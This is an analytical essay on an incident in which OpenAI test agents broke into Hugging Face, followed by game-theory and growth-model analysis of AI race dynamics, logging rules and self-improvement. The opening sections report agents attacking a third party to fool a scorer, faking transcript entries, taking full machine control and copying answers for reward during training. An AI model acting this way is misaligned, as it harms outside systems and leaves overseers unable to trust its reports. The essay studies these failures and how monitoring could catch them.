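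The agents' chains of thought helped to explain why they broke into Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed that the test's scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. From their actions alone, one might have guessed that they wanted to steal the answers. OpenAI's scorer did not actually check how agents obtained their flags, so an agent could have submitted its flag and passed, and OpenAI would have overestimated its abilities.

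The reasoning was also more honest than the record of actions. At least 96 transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another, though all the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments. The agents showed no interest in disguising their chains of thought. One noted in its own that a fake had worked, and another wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" The investigators suggest that the agents may have left their reasoning undisguised because OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought. A developer that began training on them could lose this advantage.

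Reading the logs was difficult, though. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators couldn't rule out that the agents reading the logs had lied. The work used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free.

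To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI also limited the investigators to publishing thirty verbatim snippets of the reasoning. OpenAI's own report includes almost none, which *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes.

### Cheating that training had rewarded

After the intrusion, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning and actions from millions of earlier runs and found that the trouble had started in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the result, and training strengthens whatever the model did to score well, including any cheating the grader fails to detect.

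One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the stored original, copied it and received a reward. Another had to make a social media post show a particular time but had no tool for setting it, so it gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. Both kinds of behaviour became more common during training runs that contributed to the experimental model.

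So OpenAI had paid for computing power that trained its model to cheat. If someone had read the logs at the time, the company could have fixed the faulty tasks and had a better model sooner. Someone reading the logs could also have noticed faults in ExploitGym. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

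Reading the logs might have prevented the attack. OpenAI says the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it improved that system after studying this incident, so the claim partly reflects hindsight.

The monitor would also have added only one more warning to several that OpenAI had already let pass. Axios reported on these in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By OpenAI's account, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. When a security tool raised an alarm on June 27, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken over the package store. The responders rebuilt it, and OpenAI restarted its cyber tests two days later.

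The incident was expensive for OpenAI too. Agents gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure, and the company had to rebuild some of its systems. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the experimental model and models derived from it.

OpenAI already had some of the precautions that might have helped. In preliminary tests, agents given the instructions and software setup from its coding product were over 100 times less likely to break into systems they weren't supposed to touch. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so it couldn't have kept every precaution and still run the same test. But reusing instructions that a company has already written takes very little work.

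Whether a more time-consuming precaution saves time overall depends on how often such incidents happen. If an incident would delay a developer by a month, a check that takes four and a half days saves time on average if it lowers the chance of the incident by more than 15 percentage points. If friction stretches the check to three weeks, it has to lower the chance by about 70 points. Cheating in training is common enough that a quick check could easily save more time than it takes. A check that takes weeks would save time only if the developer is otherwise likely to have a serious incident.

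### Failures that other people pay for

A developer looking for common problems doesn't need to read every log. If agents cheat in one run out of a hundred, a random sample of 500 transcripts has a better than 99% chance of containing an example. Sampling might even have worked before the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 50,000, the 1,200 on the message board were 2.4% of the total, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had about a 91% chance of including at least one of theirs. Reading all 100 would have cost around $30,000 at the investigators' average of about $300 a transcript.

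Rare sabotage is harder to catch by sampling. If an agent attempts it in one run out of a million, the sample of 500 has a 0.05% chance of including an attempt, and a developer would need about three million transcripts for a 95% chance. To stop the attempt, the developer would have to check every run before the agent acts. Self-interest can therefore justify some explanation logging, but not necessarily the kind that would catch the most dangerous behaviour.

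OpenAI's choices before July are consistent with this. It already had monitors that read chains of thought, but it had concentrated them on the agents that wrote its internal code rather than on research tests. A bad coding agent damages OpenAI's own software, while the agents in the research tests damaged Hugging Face. OpenAI may have started with the agents its staff used most, but either way, it didn't use the monitors on the research tests even though it had a good reason to.

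If most of the harm falls on others, its size makes little difference to a selfish developer. Suppose that checking every run takes three weeks and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of sabotage that would set the developer back a year. The check saves about nine hours on average, so the developer would skip it. It would skip the check even if the same sabotage could kill a million people, unless it cared about them or expected to be held responsible.

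Lawsuits, investigations and lost customers can take months or years to hurt a company. A developer that expects to gain a decisive lead within weeks has less reason to fear them, even if the failure is common.

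## The case that rules binding every competitor would remove the disadvantage

A selfish developer skips a check that mostly protects other people. If the law made every developer run the same check, none would fall behind by running it. People who take this view accept that explanation logging may be expensive, but they think the remedy is to require it of every developer, whether or not anyone finds a cheaper way to do it.

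A developer that alone accepts a 10% slowdown loses about five weeks a year to its rivals. If every developer accepts it, superintelligence arrives later, but the leader keeps its lead. In the Armstrong model, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, a rule holding both teams to a safety level of at least 0.8 would let the leader choose total safety and still win. Without the rule, the leader could go no higher than 0.2 without risking a loss.

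The same rule may still burden some developers more than others. A company that planned to switch to opaque reasoning would lose more from having to keep readable logs than one with no such plan. And the rule protects a developer only against rivals that obey it.

### What would make companies keep to a rule

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, work out when companies in a race would take care. The three worked at OpenAI at the time. In their terms, a company cooperates if it invests enough in safety and defects if it doesn't. Cooperating companies can go on competing over everything else. A company is more likely to cooperate if:

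- it trusts the others to cooperate
- it gains a lot when everyone cooperates
- it loses little if it cooperates and the others don't
- it gains little by defecting while the others cooperate
- it suffers when everyone defects

Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both log explanations and 1 point if neither does. If only one logs, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. A company that thinks its rival will log with probability p can expect 3p points from logging and 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, from skipping. Skipping is better by one point whatever p is, so trusting the rival to log isn't enough to make logging the better choice.

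A fine of 2 points for skipping logging makes logging the better choice by 1 point, again whatever the rival does. But if the regulator catches only half of the companies that skip it, the average fine is 1 point and a company has no reason to prefer logging to skipping. So a rule that formally binds every company may have no effect if nobody inspects the logs.

Fines, like lawsuits, fail if a developer gains a decisive lead by skipping logging before anyone can penalize it. Askell and colleagues think oversight in advance may work better if AI advances in a sudden leap. For logging, this would mean a regulator that can stop a training run when the logs are missing.

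Drug companies compete to be first too, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is mostly because regulation, lawsuits and customers make it expensive to sell unsafe products. They also compare two industry self-regulation schemes. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. One possible reason is that a government regulator backs the nuclear scheme and can punish operators.

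In the same paper, Askell and colleagues note that being first may not be worth much. A company that comes later can copy the leader's research and wait until the market and the law are clearer, and some business research finds that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If that is true of AI, companies have less reason to cut safety work and a rule matters less. Askell and colleagues don't predict either outcome, and they describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases, in which going first brings at least a moderate advantage.

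They also point out that the race may have no finish, with companies trying to stay ahead of each other for as long as they exist. A rule would be easier to sustain in that case, because such a race has no last round.

### Why a state might gain by holding back

Companies can ask a government to bind their rivals, but no authority can bind both the United States and China. A rule between states has to serve each state's interests, and two recent papers argue that such a rule could.

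In the first, Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument what advocates of a race believe. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. States understand this and act rationally to survive. From these assumptions they derive three dangers:

- **War.** If a rival's project would end your ability to defend yourself, you have a reason to attack its data centers before it finishes. A state can avoid this only if its rivals don't grasp what is at stake, if it can keep the project secret, or if its rivals think they can win. The first contradicts the assumptions and the second is unlikely for a project so large. The third means that the race is close, so nobody can count on winning it.
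- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat a superpower's army would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped control. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when control would be hardest.
- **Concentrated power.** Whoever controlled such a system could dominate their own country too. An American project meant to protect democracy from China could end democracy in America.

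Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma, so a state races only if it expects its rival to. In the points used above, this would mean that racing alone brings 2 instead of 4, because victory comes with these dangers. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above one half. Each state needs good evidence that the other is holding back, but nobody has to punish states for racing.

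This is a good reply to someone who wants a race because they expect superintelligence to bring total military dominance. It is weaker against someone who expects a moderate advantage, or against a company that wants to beat a rival. The claim that states could easily verify an agreement also looks doubtful. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, but in 2026 the leading companies sell their best models to the public and use closely related ones for their own research.

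### For which values stopping pays

The second paper, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), puts numbers on this choice by modeling two states that can each race or pause. If both pause, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence, but with no risk of disaster. A state that races gets there faster but accepts a 15% risk of disaster. A pause in this model therefore represents taking every precaution as much as it represents a moratorium, so the model is relevant to shared safety rules.

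A safe win is worth 1 to a state. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a disaster is worth −C to both, where C is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence. In this model, unlike the Armstrong model, a disaster can be much worse than losing to a hated rival.

The last quantity is technological uncertainty, σ. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins. When σ is higher, who wins depends more on chance, so a state gains less by going faster.

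Let r be the risk from racing and q the state's chance of losing if both pause. If its rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when

C ≥ (W/r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))q − 1.

If its rival races, the state does better by pausing only when

C ≥ ((1 − r)W/r)(e^(r/σ) − 1)q − 1.

For two equally capable states, q is one half. The last two columns below give the resulting thresholds for C, which is how bad a disaster is compared with how good a safe win is.

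| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Risk from racing (r) | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 15% | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 15% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

In the first row, both states race if they think a disaster is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If they think it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, they face a trust dilemma, and each pauses only if it is confident enough that the other will too. A government that took human extinction seriously would surely put C above 1.6, so in this model the obstacle to pausing is more likely to be distrust than a preference for racing. A smaller winner's advantage or more uncertainty makes pausing easier.

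The problem is harder when the states are unequal. If one state has a capability lead of 0.2 and C is 2, with the other values as in the first row, the leader now pauses even if its rival races. The follower races, because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, and it would pause only if C were at least 3.6. A rule would therefore have to restrain the state that is behind, which has less to lose by breaking it.

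The choice of 15% is poorly supported. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, 38% to 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction or permanent loss of control. They also cite an older survey that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%, and a typical estimate of about 5% for extinction. They don't derive 15% from these figures. The surveys concern the danger of advanced AI in general, whereas the model's figure should measure the danger that racing adds compared with taking every precaution.

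The fourth and fifth rows use 5% and 30%, instead of 15%, for the risk that racing adds. At 5%, a state needs to fear disaster nearly twice as much before it joins a mutual pause. At 30%, a mutual pause is easier to sustain, but pausing alone is much harder to justify because, in the model, a rival that takes more risk also moves faster. Changing the 15% shifts the thresholds, but a mutual pause can still be in both states' interests.

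The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. It argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing 2023 polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year, and the safety institutes that several countries then founded. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the trend has at least partly reversed in the country most important in the paper's model.

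### What companies and governments have put forward

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asks for tools to slow AI down but contains no rule. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording. So the leading companies were openly asking for a way to bind themselves and one another.

Amodei's September essay went further and proposed three steps, which The Indian Express describes. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, to check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The first step matters most for explanation logging, because the evaluators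 could see whether the logs exist and whether anyone acts on them.

On November 30 Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which turns the proposal into an outline for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists its five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

- They would assess risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
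- The government or licensed third parties would test and audit models, and the authorities could block training or use.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models would have to meet safety standards that rise with their abilities.

The waiting period applies the shared-duty argument to recursive self-improvement. If two developers finish their models 30 days apart and each waits 90 days before using its model for research, they still start that research 30 days apart. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, which is shorter than the 60 to 90 days for a wait that also binds its rivals. That difference fits the argument, but it is weak evidence of how much more a company will accept when its rivals must do the same, because Amodei presents the 14-day wait as a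 first step.

None of this is law yet. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and their leaders want a bill, but Trump may resist it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than Amodei, who calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. They have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

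Trump signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies at the White House on September 29. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It might make the companies trust each other a little more, but it doesn't change the reward for skipping a precaution. In that respect it is closer to Responsible Care than to the nuclear operators' scheme.

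### Whether any rule would keep reasoning readable

A law can require audits or logs without requiring an AI system to give its reasons. Under Illinois's audit law, an auditor might notice that a developer had promised to log its agents' reasoning and hadn't. But an auditor checks a company against the duties it already has, so an audit protects readable reasoning only if a law or policy requires it.

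The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess borrowers, to log events automatically while they run. Such a log might show when someone used the system and what data it received, but it need not show why the system rejected an applicant. AI research inside a company isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the requirement would not cover the agents that matter most in a race. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

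Neither this duty nor Amodei's five principles would stop a developer from switching to a model that reasons opaquely. A regulator could perhaps use the fifth principle to demand readable reasoning as a safety standard, but it would have to decide to do so.

Delaney, Guest and Araujo propose more direct measures in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They treat keeping reasoning readable as a coordination problem, because competition may push developers towards opaque models that perform about as well for less money. They consider voluntary agreements, domestic rules and international rules. The right choice depends on how the monitorability tax, meaning what developers give up to keep reasoning readable, compares with the benefit to society. Whatever the size of the tax, they want developers to publish tests of monitorability and governments to prepare ways of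 verifying compliance.

Redwood Research proposes that outside evaluators verify reports on the "opaque serial depth" of each leading company's models, which is roughly how long a chain of dependent steps a model can compute without writing anything down. Evaluators wouldn't need to see the designs, since they could interview employees and give them a way to report false claims. This would only require disclosure, but it would still help with the trust dilemma, because each company could learn whether its rivals had given up readable reasoning before it decided to do the same.

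The lawyers Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers shouldn't give up monitoring to gain capability.

### Who would write the rules

A company can't slow its rivals down by setting an example, but regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily," as Anthropic's Dario Amodei says in a remark quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, objects that companies can slow down whenever they like. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports his view that they are really asking the state to protect them from competition. Sacks is right that a leader can slow down alone, and Anthropic has postponed training its next model, but a leader can do this only by as much as its lead allows.

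Aidan Gomez, who founded the smaller AI company Cohere, asks why a few dominant Silicon Valley firms should set the rules for the whole world. The American Conservative argues that only rich companies could afford to comply, so the rules would create a cartel. It also notes that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

Amodei's outline limits the duties to companies near the frontier, which would answer part of this objection. Explanation logging is also less likely than a fixed yearly assessment to be used against small firms, since a company with fewer agents has fewer logs to store and read. Gomez's question about who writes the rules is harder to dismiss. An evaluator whose income depends on the company it checks has a reason to be lenient, which is an argument for letting a public body choose and pay the evaluators.

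Evaluators could also do little to enforce a logging rule without access to the logs. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property, which reasoning logs are full of. He also worries that companies could game the risk assessments. He says that after California passed SB 53, Anthropic wrote one safety document for the law alongside the policy it already had.

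Competition law could prevent companies from making their own agreement. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a joint promise to slow down may violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, because it looks like an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions give only partial protection. Amodei has therefore asked for a waiver that would let companies discuss joint limits, as Miller (2026) notes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

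Companies in a price war are also in a prisoner's dilemma, and antitrust law protects their customers by stopping the companies from agreeing to escape it. A safety waiver would need to be narrow enough that companies couldn't use it to agree on prices or keep out newcomers. An agreement to log agents' reasoning seems easier to defend than an agreement to slow down, because each company could still release whatever it liked. A court might see it differently if logging caused long delays. A law that requires logging avoids most of this difficulty because the companies don't need an agreement with each other.

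### A rival abroad

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump has said that only China would gain from a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

Verifying a treaty would be difficult even with goodwill. The Hindustan Times article mentions a proposal to sell every AI training chip with an attached system that monitors the chip's use. This would take time to introduce and would give countries a reason to hide chips.

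A treaty on explanation logging would be even harder to verify. An inspector who has counted a country's chips knows roughly how much computing it can do, but not whether its agents reason in readable text or whether a monitor reads that text. A developer could show the inspector one set of logs while running other agents without logging. To rule this out, the inspector would need to account for the work of nearly every chip and then read some of the reasoning, which might contain the developer's most valuable secrets. Inspectors might avoid seeing the secrets by checking only that a monitor had run and what alarms it had raised, but they would then have to trust the monitor.

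America could also adopt a rule without a treaty and accept a smaller lead over China. Alexander's figures implied a lead in computing power worth about 17 months. If logging delayed every American developer by five weeks a year and nothing else changed, China would need about 14 years to catch up. Two 90-day waiting periods a year could delay developers by up to six months annually, which would use up the lead in about three years. The lead may therefore be long enough to absorb logging but not every precaution at once.

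Most of the pressure to skip logging comes from rivals who are weeks behind, and these are mainly American. Alberto thinks two American companies now dominate progress at the frontier and doubts the others will catch up. A US law could bind both companies and remove most of the disadvantage of logging without China's agreement, as long as Chinese companies stayed many months behind. For this reason, Amodei wants to combine pacing with export controls on chips and stronger protection against the theft of models.

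## Whether self-improving AI would give the leader a sharp advantage

In an ordinary market, a company that falls a few weeks behind its rivals loses some sales. If AI improves itself, a company that far behind might lose far more, and the race argument depends on how much more.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems that do research in effect enlarge a developer's workforce, which then produces more capable or cheaper AI systems that enlarge it again. Better software can be used in research almost at once, whereas better chips must first be manufactured. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.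 The paper's 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

People who expect self-improving AI to decide the race usually make three claims: progress speeds up, the first developer to benefit pulls away from the others, and its lead becomes decisive. Progress can speed up without anyone pulling away. If AI tools doubled every developer's pace, the developers would all finish sooner but in the same order. A developer can also pull away without gaining a decisive lead. Its AI might be twice as good as a rival's at designing algorithms and still give it no way to stop that rival from continuing.

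### What a 5% tax costs

A small growth model shows what the loop adds to the cost of a safety measure. Let A be a developer's capability, k the basic speed of its research, and p how strongly its existing capability helps it to improve further. Capability then grows at the rate

dA/dt = k × A^p.

If p is 1, capability doubles at regular intervals. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. No real system could reach infinite capability, so the formula can only describe growth before that date.

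Suppose a developer adopts a safety measure that cuts k by 5%. It then does everything at 95% of its former speed, so it needs 1/0.95 times as long to reach any given level. A level due in 12 months takes 12.63 months, a delay of about 19 days. The delay is the same for any value of p.

The value of p affects how far ahead an untaxed rival gets in the meantime. In the table, both developers start at a capability of 1. The untaxed developer's capability would double every four months if p is 1, and would reach infinity at month 12 if p is 2.

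| Feedback | Month | Untaxed developer | Taxed developer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 6 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.05 |
| p = 1 | 12 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 1.11 |
| p = 2 | 6 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.05 |
| p = 2 | 11.4 | 20 | 10.3 | 1.95 |
| p = 2 | 11.9 | 120 | 17.3 | 6.95 |

Halfway through the year, the gap is about 5% in both cases, so nobody could tell from its size which kind of race this was. By month 11.4, if p is 2, the untaxed developer is nearly twice as capable as the taxed one, and the gap keeps widening. But the taxed developer is only 17 days behind, meaning it has reached the level its rival reached 17 days earlier. Recursion changes how much capability each lost day represents without changing the number of days lost.

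Rodriguez estimates that a one-month pause would let a competitor gain several months if AI did all the competitor's research. This may be because the competitor would make as much progress in that month as it now makes in several.

A developer might delay only once, for example by waiting a month before using a new model, instead of slowing down permanently. If p is 1 and capability doubles every four months, it falls behind its rival by a factor of 1.19 and stays behind by that factor. If p is below 1, the ratio shrinks towards 1. A head start alone lets the leader keep pulling away only if p is above 1, when the feedback is strong enough to make the growth rate itself rise.

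### How much a leader can afford

The same model shows how large a leader's break-even tax is. Suppose the leader is h months ahead of its closest rival and T months from the finish. A rival that takes no precautions needs T + h months. If the leader gives up a fraction x of its speed, it needs T/(1 − x) months, so it still arrives first when

T/(1 − x) ≤ T + h, which rearranges to x ≤ h/(T + h).

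A leader with a four-month lead and 12 months to go can give up 25% of its speed without falling behind its rival. With a one-month lead, it can give up about 8%, and with a two-week lead, 4%. If the rival also gives up 5% of its speed, a leader with a one-month lead can give up about 12%.

The feedback strength, p, does not appear in the formula, so if the outcome depends only on who arrives first, a given slowdown is just as tolerable with strong feedback as with weak. Krishnan's point that speed matters most under self-improvement is right if the outcome depends instead on the size of the gap.

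How much a leader can slow down without losing its lead depends on how much time is left in the race. If a developer with a one-month lead slowed down by 10% for a whole year, it would finish 40 days late and lose its lead. The same slowdown over only the last nine months would delay it by one month, which its lead would just cover. A developer that knew when the race would end could save the checks that slow it most for the final stretch, when its systems would be most dangerous. But nobody knows that date, and a developer that waited too long might reach it without having started the checks.

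A rival can also win by being faster. If it is one month behind when the leader has 12 months of work left, it needs to be only about 8% faster to finish at the same time. More chips or a better method could easily make that much difference, so a careful leader could keep its safety measures and still lose for a reason unrelated to them.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Whether a leader would pull away depends largely on whether AI progress would accelerate even with no more staff or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for this based on algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less computing power to train a model to a given level. Progress accelerates if making algorithms 1% more efficient raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. In the small growth model, this happens when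 p is above 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the figure has been well below 1, because discoveries get harder to make.

AI adds a second route from old discoveries to new ones, since better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps with the research. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from the research institute Epoch AI. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They assume that doubling research effort doubles efficiency, because efficiency and research resources have both roughly tripled each year over the past few years. The loop then sustains itself if 4.5 extra points are enough to double research effort again, which means an increase of about 15% per point.

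They estimate that each point has recently added about 9% to engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded.

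Even that is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence best guess of about 1.55 times for the speed-up in staff's work. Spread over the same 16 points, that is less than 3% per point.

But both figures are averages. Early models did little for research, so the latest few points may each have added much more than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

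Chan and colleagues agree that the loop has not yet reached the threshold, but they consider what would happen if AI did all the research. They use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of how much faster AI software improves when more researchers work on it. Each estimate is the ratio of the gain from extra research effort to the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates only if this ratio is above 1, and the central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) made a similar case a year earlier.

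The averages of these estimates imply a p of about 1.39. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before. After roughly 17 months, progress would be about ten times as fast as today. By then, a developer slowed 5% by safety measures would be 26 days behind a rival without them, and the rival would be about two and a half times as capable. That gap is large, but it would take well over a year to develop.

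The evidence for the estimate of 1.39 is weak. For two of the three research areas, the range of plausible values extends below 1, where progress would slow down. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on more chips. The estimate also omits factors that could make the true figure higher, such as improvements to models after their main training.

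### What Anthropic's own figures show

Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development work, meaning that Claude completes this work with only high-level human supervision (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure was 1% in March. Anthropic rated none of the work as fully autonomous (EconoTimes, 2026, *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*), so the estimates of what happens after full automation describe a stage that Anthropic has not reached.

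More automation does not necessarily speed up progress, and in September 2026 Anthropic had still found no sustained doubling of its pace. But METR reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff between August 12 and October 29, and concluded in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, a news report in Argentina's Diario Popular, progress on Anthropic's own index of test results since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

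This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research inside a leading company. It doesn't show that p is above 1, which would require progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. According to METR, Anthropic's researchers still use the models mainly as assistants. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the gain. In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which is another reason to distrust what people say about their own productivity.

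Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." He evidently thinks rivals could copy at least some of what has made Anthropic faster.

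### Where the speed-up might run out

A developer with a million AI researchers still has to find useful work for all of them. Trammell (2026) observes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find, install and test improvements, and some steps must wait for others. AI research has the same problem, because some experiments depend on earlier results and a million researchers need to avoid repeating each other's work.

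Trammell, who works at Epoch AI, thinks better tools for dividing and coordinating work can raise this ceiling. If these tools improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than AI technology as a whole, the explosion still happens but is slower. If they improve just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which of these cases is closest to the truth.

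This could make some forms of explanation logging less of a burden in a race. A developer with more AI researchers than it can put to good use doesn't slow down if it gives 5% of its computing power to a monitor. A check that makes each researcher wait would still slow the developer down, because the steps that have to happen in order would all take longer.

Tasks that only people can do impose another limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for a developer's research capacity when it has unlimited computing power:

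L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

Here L is the capacity of its human researchers, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ, a number between 0 and 1, is how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, capacity can't exceed 100 times what the researchers could manage alone. If σ is close to 0, the limit is about 10 times. Two developers with equally good staff and the same share of automated tasks would have the same limit, even if one had far more chips.

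Anthropic has already met a bottleneck of this kind. In a June 2026 paper, it said that Claude was writing code faster than people could review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. An explanation log would add to such bottlenecks only if people, rather than just a model, had to read it.

The growth model treats the 5% tax as a reduction in the basic speed of research, but a check could also weaken the self-improvement loop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from epidemiology, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one other. His "reproduction number" for AI research is above 1 if each gain in capability leads to a larger one in the next round of development. Extra research effort speeds up progress without changing this number, but the number falls if useful AI-written work gets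 stuck in review and never reaches the next model. If the number were 1.04, losing 5% of the useful work would push it below 1, and small gains would fade instead of growing.

A check that weakened the self-improvement loop would cause a delay of more than 19 days. If each doubling of capability enlarged the research workforce by 93% instead of 100%, p in the formula that Chan and colleagues use would fall from 1.39 to 1.32. A capability level twenty times today's, otherwise due in 12 months, would then arrive about 33 days late. So in a race driven by self-improvement, delays in putting AI's discoveries to use matter more than the computing power a monitor consumes.

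Burtsev also includes the time a developer needs to turn an improvement into a working successor, which the small growth model leaves out. However much research a developer does, its advantage can multiply by no more than the reproduction number in each development cycle. If that number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, a small advantage grows by at most 50% every six months. A leader is therefore unlikely to pull far ahead in a few weeks unless cycles become much shorter. Large training runs alone can now take three months or more, though developers can also improve a model after its main training.

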